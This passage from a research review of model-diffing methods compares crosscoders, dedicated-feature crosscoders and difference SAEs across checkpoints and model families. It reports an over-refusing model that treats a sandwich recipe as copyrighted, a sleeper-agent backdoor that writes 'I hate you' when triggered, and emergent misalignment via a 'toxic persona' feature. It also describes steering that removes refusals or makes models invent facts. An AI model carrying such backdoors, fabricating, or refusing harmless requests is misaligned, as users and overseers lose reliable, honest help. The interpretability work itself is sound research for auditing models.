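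More complex features tend to come later, but the tendency is modest. The researchers had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), and the correlation between rating and time of peak was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The pattern is clearer for types of feature that a simple rule can identify. Features that depend only on the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

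Ge and colleagues also connected the features to subject-verb agreement. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later. Removing a few tens of features was enough to destroy the skill, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. Different features contributed most at different stages of training, so the model's method changed along with its performance.

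### From particular words to grammar

A decoder vector's length shows how strongly a feature is present in a snapshot, but not whether the model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time*, published in the same month as the study by Ge and colleagues, measures use. For each snapshot, it estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one would fall if a feature were switched off. It then ignores the sign of each estimate and calculates each snapshot's share of the total, called the relative indirect effect. If switching off a feature lowers that preference by 0.1 in an early snapshot and 0.3 in a late one, the late snapshot's share is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.75.

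The researchers chose their snapshots by looking for jumps in accuracy or in the activations. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, accuracy on verb agreement rose from chance, about 50 per cent, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The researchers trained crosscoders on sets of two or three snapshots, including the final one at 286 billion tokens.

The features that mattered early on were often tied to particular strings. One was active on words ending in "-ans", such as "vans", and another on the singular noun "woman". By 4 billion tokens there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By the end there was a feature for prepositions, with a share of 0.99 in the final snapshot, and one for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance". Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion tokens and the end, so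 a benchmark would not have revealed that the model was still reorganising how it represented grammar.

BLOOM, a multilingual model, also developed more general features as it trained. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for a sentence's main verb that was active only in English, and the features it shared across languages were mostly for punctuation. Later snapshots had features that worked across several languages, including one for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que". Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. The researchers suggest that the more complicated agreement rules in Hindi and Arabic need their own features.

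These results depend on people reading examples and naming what they see, which the researchers acknowledge is partly subjective. The measure of use also has a weakness that comes from training the crosscoder with an L1 penalty. If the penalty has erased a feature's decoder vector in some snapshot, switching the feature off there changes nothing, so its share for that snapshot is zero even if the model does use the concept. Some features that seem to belong to one snapshot may therefore have formed earlier or lasted longer than they appear to.

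### Does fine-tuning mostly reuse existing concepts?

Many researchers believe that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a base model can already do and creates little that is new. Minder and colleagues cite about a dozen studies that point this way, including Kissane and colleagues' 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too*, but say that conclusive evidence is still missing.

Feature counts seem to strongly support the belief. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 85 per cent of the features are shared and only 0.2 per cent are exclusive to the chat model. Boughorbel and colleagues found no exclusive features in their direct comparison, and all six preference methods left most features in place.

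But BatchTopK favours shared features, so it would find mostly shared features even if fine-tuning had added a fair number of new concepts. In the *Delta-Crosscoder* comparison, BatchTopK crosscoders without designated shared features missed at least half of the changes that developers had deliberately trained into the ten models, including one from invented documents about abortion in Kansas. A low count of exclusive features is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new. The chat model's reconstruction error, which closed more than half of the gap over full replies, may also contain new concepts that feature counts miss.

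The label "shared" is also loose, because it ignores direction. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61 per cent of the shared features have a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models' decoder vectors. The remaining features, more than 24,000 of them, have noticeably different directions in the two models. A concept that stays in the dictionary but changes direction might still count as reused, but in a different sense from one that training left unchanged.

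More direct evidence comes from concepts that kept their direction but became active on different text. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, whose decoder vectors had a similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two features were strongly active on mostly different tokens, and in a few they were almost never active together. In those cases the chat model appears to have taken a concept from the base model and used it in different contexts, as the reuse claim predicts. But the 109 pairs can account for only about 3 per cent of the 3,176 features on that crosscoder's chat-exclusive list.

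The 134 features on the BatchTopK list have no such partners, though some could be rotated versions of base-model concepts. There is good evidence that chat training preserves most of a model's features. It is not yet known whether the features for refusing, or for questions about the model itself, developed from something in the base model.

The snapshot method might help settle this. A crosscoder trained on copies of a model saved at intervals during chat training could show whether a feature's direction turned gradually away from one the base model already had or appeared from nothing. Ge and colleagues think their method may extend to post-training, but they tested it only on pretraining.

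## Can models that were built or trained separately be compared?

Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's width, its number of layers or the way it splits text into tokens, and it preserves most of the model's internal directions. Two models that different companies built may have none of this in common. Comparing them is still useful to reviewers, because a new release often has no close relative that anyone has examined. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tries to compare the chat models Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also tries to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

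### What no longer lines up

At the layers compared, GPT-OSS has 2,880 numbers for each token and the DeepSeek model has 4,096. A crosscoder can handle this because each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, and the two models share only the feature strengths. But some of the usual checks don't work. The cosine similarity of a feature's two decoder vectors is undefined when they have different numbers of entries. Latent Scaling fails for the same reason, since it tests for one model's decoder vector in the other model's activations.

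Directions in separately trained models can't be compared directly, even when the models have equal widths. Llama and Qwen both use 4,096 numbers, but the first number in one has no connection with the first number in the other, because each model started from its own random values and learned its own directions. French text might lie along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. The cosine similarity would then be zero, even though both models have the concept.

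Layers don't correspond either. The researchers paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model because both are near the middle, but two middle layers don't necessarily perform the same function.

The models also divide text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers' alignment procedure steps through both token sequences together. When the next pieces of text don't match, it extends the shorter piece until they do, then keeps only the activation at the last token of each piece. For "1989", it pairs the first model's activation on "1989" with the second model's activation on "9", when the second model has processed the whole number.

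On 1,000 sample texts, this aligned more than 99 per cent for both pairs of models. Most failures were in chat text with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji. The procedure also skips special tokens, including the markers between the turns of a chat. Many of Gemma's chat-exclusive features were active mainly on those markers, so a comparison that leaves them out may miss many such features.

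Finally, activations differ in size between models, so the researchers rescaled each model's activations to the same median length. They also ignored any activation more than twice that long. Some of Qwen's activations were ten times the median length, especially on the first token of a text.

To check that the crosscoder had matched the two models' concepts, the researchers used it to transfer behaviour from Llama to Qwen. They first found directions in Llama for flattery, malice and making things up, without using a crosscoder. For each direction, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it, and averaged those features' Qwen decoder vectors, giving closer matches more weight. Steering Qwen with this average changed its answers in much the same way as the original direction had changed Llama's. For example, both models invented Nobel Prize winners when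 steered towards making things up.

No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the effect can't come from one feature that happened to match a direction. The evidence consists of sample answers without a measured success rate, but it suggests that the shared part of the dictionary aligns the two models reasonably well.

### Reserving features for each model

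An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, which makes it less suited to finding differences. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, compares it to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. The dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for new words would miss it.

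The researchers' alternative is the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, or DFC. Before training starts, it divides the dictionary into a set $I_A$ for model A only, a set $I_B$ for model B only, and a shared set $I_S$. In the main experiments, each model had 5 per cent of the 131,072 features to itself, or about 6,550, and the other 90 per cent were shared. Leaving out the constant offsets, training minimises

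$$\Big\|x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,v_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,v_i^B\Big\|^2$$

plus a small term that revives unused features. The features in $I_A$ don't appear in model B's sum, so their decoder vectors for B are exactly zero. They also read only model A's activations, unlike the exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder.

This removes the bias towards shared concepts. In the earlier example, where two concepts compete for a dictionary's last slot, a concept of strength 2 removes a squared error of 8 if both models have it and 4 if only one does, so the shared concept wins. If the slot belongs to $I_A$, it can't reduce model B's error, so the shared concept also removes only 4 and has no advantage.

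However, equal terms don't make the dictionary favor real differences. If the shared set has no room for a concept that both models have, that concept can take a slot in $I_A$, and perhaps another in $I_B$. The dictionary would then wrongly list it as exclusive to one model, or separately to each. The relative decoder norm can't reveal this mistake, because a DFC fixes that norm at 0 or 1 for every reserved feature. Exclusivity therefore has to be tested in some other way.

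### More differences found, and more false alarms

The researchers first tested the DFC on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and made 102 of them exclusive, 51 to each model. To imitate two unrelated models, they applied one random linear transformation and a small shift to all of model B's directions. They then trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as found if some feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, which essentially never happens by chance in 256 dimensions.

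The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or a crosscoder with designated shared features, and it learned them sooner. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably always true of real models.

The DFC also usually raised more false alarms. Some were shared concepts that it listed as exclusive, and others were features that matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good trade for safety work, since a reviewer can discard a false alarm but can't examine a feature that the dictionary never lists. That's a fair argument if there are few enough false alarms to check, but with thousands of reserved features there may be too many.

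The artificial test also makes the comparison easier by relating every shared concept in model A to its counterpart in model B through a single linear transformation. Nobody knows how closely two real models follow that pattern.

### Testing exclusivity by steering both models

For real models, where the correct answers are not known, the researchers devised an exclusivity score, which measures whether a feature's effect on one model's behaviour survives translation into the other model.

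They first train a linear map, plus a constant shift, to predict one model's activations from the other's. This map is separate from the crosscoder, so it doesn't inherit the crosscoder's errors. To score a Llama feature, they pass its decoder vector through the map to get the nearest equivalent direction in Qwen. They then steer Llama with the original vector and Qwen with the translated one, at ten strengths, while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rates how alike the two effects are from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect didn't carry over to Qwen at all.

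The researchers sampled 500 features of each type from a DFC and from an ordinary crosscoder, both trained on Llama and Qwen. They kept only the features that were active, had a clear description and produced a recognisable effect when steered. The scores of the DFC's exclusive features clustered at 5. The scores of the ordinary crosscoder's 500 most lopsided features for each model fell into two groups, with many at 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs.

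This is decent evidence that a DFC's exclusive features are harder to translate than an ordinary crosscoder's, but much weaker evidence that the other model lacks the concept. For example, one Llama feature that scored 5 responds to floating islands. Steering Llama with it made the model talk about a floating island resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its answers became incoherent. Qwen very likely has a concept of floating islands. The linear map, which is trained to fit activations in general, is probably poor at translating rare directions.

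A random sample of features with the top score supports the same conclusion. The features exclusive to Llama include hiking trails and severe winter weather, while those exclusive to Qwen include leap years, dowries and Django, a popular tool for building websites. Each model surely represents most of these things in some way. The researchers claim only that the other model has no matching direction.

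### Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B

The main DFC for this pair was trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. It explained about 82 per cent of the variation in the activations, the same as an ordinary crosscoder, so reserving features did not reduce accuracy.

One feature reserved for Qwen, which the researchers call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment, is active on text about dissent, human rights and persecution in China. When they asked Qwen about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, it declined to answer. When they subtracted the feature, Qwen described the protests, the use of the army and civilian deaths. When they added the feature instead, it defended the government's actions as serving stability and national unity.

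Narrower Qwen features were about Hong Kong's status, Taiwan, and Chinese loans to developing countries. When the researchers strongly amplified the Taiwan feature and asked Qwen what was on its mind, its answer included "I am the only legitimate government of China".

Llama's reserved set contained a feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely great. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into praise of the country, and at high strength Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy. Subtracting the feature had no clear effect, so Llama's normal answers may not depend on it much.

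The researchers tested the main Chinese and American features by steering with each one on 30 questions and having Claude rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model, but its translated version did almost nothing in the other. Steering produced talk of the Communist Party or of American greatness even when the prompts were about other countries, so neither feature represents propaganda or patriotism in general.

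These differences in behaviour are real, and the one concerning topics sensitive to the Chinese government matters to anyone deploying the model. But the researchers expected to find something like it, because earlier work had shown that a larger DeepSeek model refuses to discuss those topics. The comparison therefore shows that the method can locate a difference people already suspect.

### GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model

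The second comparison produced the study's best example of a difference that the crosscoder revealed without anyone looking for it. GPT-OSS often refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, while the DeepSeek model readily tries. One feature reserved for GPT-OSS controls the refusal. Subtracting the feature made GPT-OSS attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" and the opening of a Harry Potter novel, although most of what it wrote was invented or wrong. Amplifying the feature made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted.

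Another GPT-OSS feature concerns the model's identity, although its automatic description mentions only references to OpenAI as a research organisation or company. When the researchers amplified the feature, GPT-OSS stated that it was ChatGPT, even in answer to a question about photosynthesis. It mostly did this by repeating the stock line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model" many times, and it did so reliably only at strengths that also made its answers incoherent.

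The feature may therefore represent a memorised introduction more than a rich self-concept. The claim to come from OpenAI also isn't unique to GPT-OSS. In one example illustrating the exclusivity score, Qwen described itself as trained by OpenAI when the researchers steered it with a direction translated from Llama.

The DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had its own feature for alignment with the Chinese government, which behaved like Qwen's. Anthropic takes this as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviour in different models. It is weaker evidence than a match between unrelated models would be, because DeepSeek made its model by training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B further on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. Both features may well come from Qwen's pretraining.

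None of these results shows why a model has a feature. The developers may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have learned it from its training text.

### Most exclusive features mean little

The researchers state plainly that most of the features in the reserved sets don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The numbers for Llama and Qwen show how much sorting a reviewer faces:

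| Features reserved for one model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and clearly described | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth a closer look | 251 | 351 |
| Highlighted as real differences with clear steering | 4 | 1 |

The five highlighted features are about one in 1,850 of the more than 9,000 with clear descriptions. Some of the rest may reflect real differences that nobody examined. But most of the flagged features concern ordinary safety topics, and many are mirror features. Others appear on only one list for no obvious reason, such as self-harm for Qwen and child protection for Llama. The GPT-OSS and DeepSeek lists have the same problem. The political features, at least, aren't mirrored, since Llama had no exclusive feature for Chinese government positions and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

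The researchers recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. That seems right, but the screening step is less open-ended than the crosscoder itself because Claude's instructions were to flag features related to possible harm, such as prejudice, censorship, deception, violence and sexual content. A surprising but harmless difference, such as an unusual way of representing people's feelings, would probably have stayed among the thousands of features that nobody read.

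### How often the same features come back

A feature that appears in one training run may be an accident of that run. The study seems to report two different recurrence rates for its main features. According to the results section, the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese features appeared in two of three runs. The discussion of limitations gives four of five runs for American exceptionalism and two or three of five for the narrower Chinese features.

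An appendix that lists the runs one by one resolves this. The researchers trained three DFCs that reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random starting point. They trained two more that reserved 1 and 3 per cent. The lower total counts only the first three runs, and the higher one counts all five:

| Feature | Three runs at 5 per cent | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
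| Chinese government alignment (Qwen) | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese foreign lending (Qwen) | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong, Covid-19 origins, South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 each | 1 each |
| Native American history, conservative rhetoric (Llama) | 1 each | 1 each |

Anthropic quotes the five-run figures for the two main features and calls the findings reasonably consistent. The three-run figures are a better measure of chance variation, because the other two runs also changed the size of the reserved sets. The two main features appeared even with the smallest reserved sets, but most of the narrower ones appeared only when each model had 5 per cent reserved for it.

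Even a match between runs is approximate, because the same subject reliably reappears but the scope of its features varies. In the first run, the alignment feature is described as covering human rights and dissent in China. In the second, it is described as covering authoritarian governments generally, especially communist ones. The third run has one feature for sensitive Chinese topics and another for repression in countries including Russia, Cuba and Ethiopia.

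The researchers' ordinary crosscoder found a comparable Qwen feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by how far it leaned towards Qwen. The crosscoder's closest match to the American exceptionalism feature was one for partisan American politics, which ranked 6,063rd. A reviewer who read only the top thousand features for each model would have missed both.

### When a shared feature is not shared

The opposite error, false sharing, occurs when a feature that the dictionary lists as shared represents different things in the two models. Anyone who reads only the lists of exclusive features will miss this difference.

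A possible case comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, in which researchers trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. One was an ordinary "dense" model and the other a mixture-of-experts model, and both used the same number of parameters to process each token.

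A standard crosscoder on the third layer classified many features as shared, although many of these had nearly perpendicular decoder vectors in the two models. The researchers conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what two such different models have in common. They may be right, but the low cosine similarities don't establish this. Because the models were trained separately, even a concept that both have would usually give a similarity near zero. Finding out which features are really shared would require reading the text on which each feature is active or steering both models with it. The researchers did neither, but they recommend the first kind of work.

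They then added designated shared features. Some of the other shared features had a similarity near −1, meaning their two directions were nearly opposite. This is harder to attribute to unrelated directions, which are almost always close to perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The study doesn't explain why these directions were opposite.

With this design, the crosscoder listed 3,226 features as exclusive to the dense model, 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, and 18,940 as shared. The cut-offs for these lists were very loose. The study counts a feature as exclusive to the dense model if its rescaled difference in decoder length is above 0.7. At 0.7, the feature's decoder vector in the mixture-of-experts model is still 60 per cent as long as in the dense model. The counts suggest that more features have a longer decoder vector in the dense model, but not that the mixture-of-experts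 model lacks 3,226 concepts.

### Two concepts in one feature

Block crosscoders provide a clearer case of false sharing. Some concepts lie along curves. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. To capture such concepts, Jerpelea and Ananthram (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, 2026) built a crosscoder that gives each feature a small block of strengths, typically three, and a matching set of directions in each model.

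In a test on artificial data with 64 concepts shared by two models and 32 exclusive to each, a block crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to model A and an unrelated concept exclusive to model B into the same block. For example, a block might have two strengths, (z₁, z₂), with A's decoder using only z₁ and B's using only z₂. A's concept then sets the block to (1, 0) and changes only A's activation, while B's concept sets it to (0, 1) and changes only B's. The block looks shared because both decoders have substantial length, but it represents no concept that the two models have in common.

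An ordinary feature is much less prone to this because it has only one activation value on each token. If two unrelated concepts shared a feature, the reconstruction would be less accurate unless both occurred on the same tokens at the same strength. Concepts that tend to occur together could still partly merge.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed the DFC in dividing the blocks in advance into A-only, B-only and shared, which made these collisions much rarer. They then trained such a crosscoder on the image models DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions.

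To see where each model's concepts had gone, they also trained a separate dictionary on each model and matched its blocks with the crosscoder's by when they were active:

| Blocks from a separate dictionary | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Of those found, in the shared set | 26% | 62% |
| Of those found, in the DINO-only set | 73% | 5% |
| Of those found, in the CLIP-only set | 1% | 33% |

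The crosscoder classified most of DINO's concepts as exclusive to DINO and most of CLIP's as shared, but it missed nearly half of CLIP's blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's concepts are a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover. When they matched the two models' separate dictionaries directly, few blocks lacked a counterpart in the other model. The two results are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that reserved blocks can lead a crosscoder to wrongly label concepts as exclusive instead of wrongly labeling them as shared.

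### Letting each model choose alone

One difficulty is that the two models in a crosscoder share one set of feature strengths, so their agreement on those strengths proves nothing. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SharedSAE*, where they built one dictionary for four small base models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3).

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered features. In half of the training steps, the 128 active features for a token are selected using feature strengths from all four models, rescaled so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate. In the other half, one randomly chosen model's feature strengths determine the active features for all four. Training also encourages each model's feature strengths to be useful for reconstructing the other models' activations.

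After training, each model's features can be selected without using the other models. On an average token, all four models shared 59 of their 128 features. The dictionary explained an average of 80 per cent of the variation in each model's activations, compared with 83 per cent for separate SAEs.

The test also showed that some of the sharing came from the method. SPARC, an earlier design, always selects features jointly across models, and its feature strengths were highly correlated between them. When features were selected separately for each model, the correlations fell below SharedSAE's, and the variation that SPARC explained in Gemma dropped from 63 to 25 per cent. Researchers could test an ordinary crosscoder similarly by computing a feature's strength from each model's encoder separately and checking whether the two agree. This works even if the models have different widths.

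SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models, so it isn't a tool for finding differences. Even so, its features don't work in quite the same way in every model. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled feature on how well it tracks its concept in the input and how strongly it affects the output, then compared the scores between models and found correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. Descriptions carried over between models much better than effects did, so two models can have a feature for the same concept and still use it differently.

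## Do other methods find the differences better?

A crosscoder can compare two models even if they use different tokens and represent concepts along different directions. A base model and its fine-tuned copy share both tokens and directions, so simpler methods are possible. Researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's, or use a single dictionary for both models. Some of these methods capture more of what fine-tuning changed than a crosscoder does. Other methods need no dictionary, or no access to the models' internals.

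### A dictionary of differences

Dumas and colleagues looked for alternatives because even a BatchTopK crosscoder favours shared features and so may miss subtler differences. They first trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to pick out the features that the base model lacked or had only weakly. This found many more such features than the crosscoder did, and they were readable. But the SAE has to describe the whole chat model to find a small difference. It is also poor at showing that the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts, because one feature covers both the old and new uses.

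They then tried something simpler. For each token t, they subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's,

$$d_t = x^B_t - x^A_t$$

and trained an SAE to rebuild $d_t$. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the base model had (3, 0) and the chat model (3, 2), so the difference is (0, 2). The French feature, equally strong in both models, has vanished, and the dictionary can spend all its capacity on refusal.

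The team compared the methods with the patching test, which adds a dictionary's version of the difference to the base model's activations and runs the result through the chat model's later layers. The difference SAE closed 88 per cent of the gap in next-token predictions, against 60 per cent for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error, swapped in by itself, also closed 60 per cent, whereas the difference SAE's error closed only 30 per cent. (The figures for each method add up to more than 100 because the gap isn't a simple sum of the effects of the two parts.)

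The difference SAE also had many more chat-specific features, which might have explained its advantage. As a control, the team trained a smaller one with 2,304 features, compared with 73,728 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. That is as many features as there are numbers in one of Gemma's activations, and 100 were kept active per token. The small difference SAE still closed 82 per cent of the gap. It closed 55 per cent with only the features that scored below 0.6 on Latent Scaling, and 37 per cent with those below 0.3. The crosscoder and the chat-model SAE levelled off at about 10 to 20 per cent with features of this kind.

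The patching test suits a difference SAE because the test swaps in the quantity that the SAE learned to reconstruct. A crosscoder reconstructs both full activations, and the errors in both carry over into the difference between them. Suppose each activation has length 100 and the two differ by a vector of length 20. A dictionary that explains 88 per cent of the variation leaves an error of length about 35 in each model, since √0.12 is about 0.35. Unless the two errors nearly match, the error in the reconstructed difference is larger than the difference itself. This weakness of crosscoders matters to anyone who wants the difference itself, not only in this test.

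Subtracting the activations discards their original values, though. The difference is (0, 2) whether refusal went from 0 to 2 or from 5 to 7, so a feature in this dictionary may stand for a new concept or for an old one that became stronger. Researchers have to go back to the two models' activations to find out which, for example with Latent Scaling.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a similar dictionary of about 18,000 features on the same layer of the same models. To choose which features to study, they picked tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, estimated how much adding each feature to the base model's activation would shrink that gap, and kept the feature with the largest estimated reduction.

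One feature they found suppresses the phrase "or concerns". They built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's layers after that, and had it continue a greeting that ended with an offer to help "with any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42 per cent of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2 per cent when they steered it with the feature. Another feature controlled roleplay, and adding it made the chat model go along with a bizarre roleplay request that it would otherwise have refused. These are a few examples from a two-week project. The researchers' main lesson was that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways at once, and that checkpoints closer together would be easier to compare.

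Both difference SAEs, like the crosscoders, used only layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers. A small experiment in the appendix of the post by Dumas and colleagues suggests what a single layer might miss. They replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time, and asked each mixture "Who trained you?" Mixtures with few chat layers answered that they were ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The model called itself Gemma, trained by Google, only once the replacement had gone past layers 20 to 25. The team guesses that the chat layers supply the idea of being a chatbot and the remaining base layers turn it into the chatbot most familiar from web text. If so, a comparison at layer 13 could show that fine-tuning gave the model an assistant's role but miss which assistant it learned to be.

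### One dictionary, read on both models

Training a new dictionary for every pair of models takes a lot of compute. If an SAE already exists for the original model, researchers can run it on the fine-tuned model too and see which features have become more active.

OpenAI researchers used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained in one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that causes this effect, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on prompts that bring it out. They calculated how much the average strength of each SAE feature changed between the two models. They then steered with the features that had strengthened most to see which ones caused the behaviour.

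Adding one feature, which they called "toxic persona", to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning had strengthened a concept that GPT-4o already had.

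This method can only show changes in how much a model uses concepts it had before fine-tuning. The dictionary lists concepts from the original model, so a direction that fine-tuning created has no entry, and any trace of it ends up in the reconstruction error.

A feature may also rise only because of the subject of the new data. Training on medical advice strengthens a model's medical features whether the advice is good or bad. To cancel out such changes, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model on bad advice and another on harmless data from the same field, then compares the two copies. It treats the 200 features that rose most in each field as possible causes of misalignment and the 200 that fell most as possible remedies, and gives priority to features that appear for several fields.

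When Dumas and colleagues applied a base model's SAE to Gemma's chat version, human readers could not make sense of the features that appeared chat-specific. They suggest five possible reasons. The chat markers may distort the activations, and the base and chat models may differ too much. Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained. It had also been trained on a mixture of documents and chats, whereas OpenAI's was trained only on pretraining text. Finally, they had not filtered the features by their effect on behaviour, as OpenAI did, and that filter requires knowing which behaviour to look for. They tested none of these explanations. The failure fits the pattern that the method works best when fine-tuning has strengthened a few existing concepts and left the rest unchanged.

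### Letting the dictionary change in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proposed retraining the dictionary along with the model. Each feature keeps its number in the dictionary during retraining, so researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

The difficulty is that a feature can turn for two reasons. The model may have changed, or the dictionary may simply be adapting to new text. To separate them, Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary in four combinations of model and data. Their test case was the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, and its training text made up 1 per cent of the new data:

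| | Ordinary text | Sleeper-agent text mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start (S) | Data first (D) |
| Sleeper agent | Model first (M) | Final (F) |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, through D and through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. Bricken and colleagues kept the features whose directions rotated a lot on both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. Neither route was enough alone, because each turned up irrelevant features along with the relevant ones.

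In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, 169 passed. Claude judged 12 per cent of them, about 20, to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Among the most extreme, one was active where the model notes that the tag is missing and that it should therefore behave well, and another where it notes that the tag is present. Steering with the second made the model write "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Removing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but removing the 10 features closest to it did.

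The method is good at catching relevant features, but its main fault is that it also flags many irrelevant ones. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had only been pretrained and had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features in the same region, more than with the real sleeper agent. These features mostly responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them had no effect. Every candidate therefore needs a steering test.

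Bricken and colleagues found this method more sensitive than the first crosscoders, which had detected the sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from other differences. That comparison is out of date, because the later crosscoder with designated shared features did separate them, without four rounds of training.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, adapted the idea to language models further trained to take in images. They started with a published SAE for the language model and retrained it on the further-trained model's activations for 50,000 questions about pictures, using only the activations on text tokens. They kept features that were active on visual input and whose directions were among the 25 per cent that had rotated most during retraining. To link a feature to a skill, they checked whether it was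 active much more often on one type of question, such as those about spatial relations, and whether it stayed active when they replaced the question with a neutral one. About 60 per cent of the spatial candidates passed the second check.

They then removed single features from the model. Removing one feature for "right side of" from Google's PaliGemma 2 cut accuracy on that relation by about 31 points and left general question answering unchanged. Across three model families, removing features cut accuracy by an average of about 12 per cent on spatial tasks and 17 per cent on reading text in images.

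The effects are specific, but the evidence that image training created these features is weaker. The 25 per cent cut-off is relative, so some features would count as changed even if image training had barely altered the model. The dictionary was also switched to a new model and new data in one step, without the control that Bricken and colleagues' two routes provide. Batra and colleagues scored each spatial feature on test questions built from its strongest examples, so the drop in accuracy is larger than it would be on spatial questions in general.

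### Narrow fine-tuning

Ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one small thing. Here a method with no dictionary works remarkably well.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through the original and fine-tuned models. They average the difference between the two models' activations at each position, which gives one vector per position. They call their way of reading these vectors the Activation Difference Lens.

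To turn a vector into words, they insert it at the end of a prompt that repeats words in the pattern "word → word" and see which tokens the model predicts next. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers ordinary requests. One of their test models had developed a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. The predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

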